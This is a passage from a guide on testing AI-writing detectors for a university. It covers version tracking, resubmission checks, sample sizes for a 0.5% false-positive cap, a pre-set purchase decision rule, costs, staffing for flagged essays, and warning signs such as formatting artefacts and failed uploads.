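2. **Record versions and dates.** For its June test, Epoch AI listed Pangram 3.3.2, GPTZero 2026-05-11-base and Originality.ai Turbo 3.0.2, and warned that detectors can change without notice. If a product shows no version, record the time of each upload and save the vendor's release notes. Turnitin uses separate models for different languages, so each language needs its own entry. Keep the AI texts too, because OpenAI's *Deprecations* page says the company regularly retires older models.
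3. **Submit everything within a week, in random order.** If all the human texts go in on Monday and the AI texts on Thursday, an update on Wednesday will affect only one group.
4. **Resubmit a sample.** Upload 60 of the texts again on the first day and once more on the last. Labels that change on the same day point to random variation, while changes that appear only on the last day suggest an update. After an update, run all the texts through that detector again.
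5. **Keep the raw outputs.** Save scores, labels, confidence levels, error messages and full reports. Turnitin's *AI writing detection model* notes explain that an update leaves old reports unchanged, and that a resubmitted text gets a score from the new model. A tester who didn't save the first report may therefore be unable to reproduce it.
6. **Set the date and the events that trigger a retest.** An update to the detector can change the false positive rate, so it calls for a new check on human texts. A new language model mainly affects how much AI text the detector misses, so it calls for new AI texts.

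The 2020 group's rule of retesting every tool or none also suits detectors. If only one vendor's detector were retested, the test would compare its newer version with its rivals' older ones.

### A plan for 20,000 essays a year

Suppose a university checks 20,000 essays a year and sets a policy cap of 0.5%. At the cap, the detector would flag up to 100 honest essays a year. The university forbids AI-written passages but allows AI to correct grammar. It has an archive of 3,000 unpublished essays from before 2020, each by a different student.

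By the usual sample-size formula, the university must test a detector on 598 human texts, with none flagged, to show that it is within the cap. If the university allows one flag, it needs about 950 texts.

| Human texts | Flags allowed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.1% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 598 | 0 | 55% | 5% |
| 950 | 1 | 75% | 5% |
| 3,000 | 8 | Over 99% | 4% |

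Using 950 essays per test makes the archive last for three tests, so the university will still have essays next year that no vendor has seen. However, a detector with a true rate of 0.1% will fail one test in four. Using the whole archive at once would give the fairest test of a good detector.

Each detector then gets the following texts:

| Type of text | Number |
|---|---|
| Old coursework | 950 |
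| Supervised writing by current students | 300 |
| Human drafts with grammar corrected by AI | 60 |
| Wholly AI-written: 4 models × 3 prompts × 3 genres × 5 topics | 180 |
| Mixed: human and AI paragraphs | 60 |
| Total | 1,550 |

With the 120 repeat uploads, that makes 1,670 runs per detector. The Decoder reports that Pangram 4 costs 5 cents per 100 words, a two- to tenfold increase, so 2025 prices of a few cents per passage are already out of date. If the texts average 1,500 words, testing Pangram 4 would cost about $1,250, and checking 20,000 essays a year would cost $15,000.

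The university tests three detectors and fixes this decision rule before the first upload:

1. Reject a detector that flags more than one of the 950 old essays.
2. Reject it if it flags five or more of the 300 supervised texts, or two or more of the 60 corrected drafts. A detector exactly at the cap would do either of these less than 4% of the time.
3. Reject it if it catches fewer than 154 of the 180 AI-written texts, or fewer than 30 of the 45 by any one model.
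4. Of the detectors that remain, choose the one that flags the most mixed texts. If the leaders are within ten texts of each other, choose the one with the clearest reports.
5. If none remains, buy none.

Catching 154 of the 180 supports a claim that the detector catches at least 80% of such texts. The separate minimum for each model is needed because a detector could reach 154 by catching every text from three models and only 19 of 45 from the fourth. If the fourth were the chatbot that most students use, the overall figure would be badly misleading.

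Testing more detectors also raises the chance of buying a bad one. If three detectors all have a true false positive rate of 0.5% and make unrelated errors, there is a 14% chance that at least one will pass the first rule by luck.

The university should also make sure it has enough staff to follow up on flagged essays. If 10% of the essays are AI-written and the detector catches 80% of them, it will flag 1,600 AI-written essays and up to 90 honest ones a year. If reading drafts and talking to the student takes an hour per essay, the follow-up is roughly a full-time job. If the university can't spare that much staff time, it should check fewer essays.

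The university runs the full test every summer with 950 unused essays. When the vendor announces a new version during the year, the university uploads the previous human texts again. The vendor may have trained on them, so a clean result would prove little, but a rise in false flags would be a good reason to stop using the detector until a new test. When students start using a new language model, the university generates another 45 texts with the same prompts and topics. If the detector catches fewer than 30 of them, teachers need to know that an unflagged essay may well come from that model.

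### Three signs that a test has gone wrong

If more than two of the 60 texts uploaded more than once change label on the same day, the detector is too unstable to base any decision on a single result. The tester should find out why the labels changed before comparing the detector's error rates with those of other products.

**Results are missing from one group.** The University of Bristol's *Turnitin AI detection interruption of service* notice describes a disruption from 1 to 5 January, after which users had to resubmit the affected work to get a report. Recording those missing reports as "not flagged" would have made the detector appear to miss AI texts and to clear human ones. Two of Epoch AI's passages failed in a bulk upload to Originality.ai, and the researchers rescored them by hand. The flags, non-flags and errors for each type of text should add up to the number of uploads.

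If changing a text's format changes its label, the detector may be reacting to how the tester prepared the files. For their own classifiers, Nakajima and Mizuno converted curly quotation marks, long dashes and similar characters to plain ones. This changed 46% of the AI rewrites but only 17% of the human abstracts, so a classifier could have identified many rewrites by their typography. They also removed chatbot remarks such as "Here is a rewritten version" from some of the texts. Epoch AI's shortened GPT-5.5 passages ended mid-thought, so it cut the last sentences of other passages as well.

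File types can cause similar trouble. Las Vergnas notes that, according to the documentation for Pangram 4.1, extracting text from PDFs can introduce errors, and the detector is not meant to judge reference sections. Before the main test, the tester can upload 20 human and 20 AI texts both as PDFs and as plain text, with the references removed. If the labels differ between formats, the tester should upload all the texts as plain text, and the university should find out which format its teachers will use.
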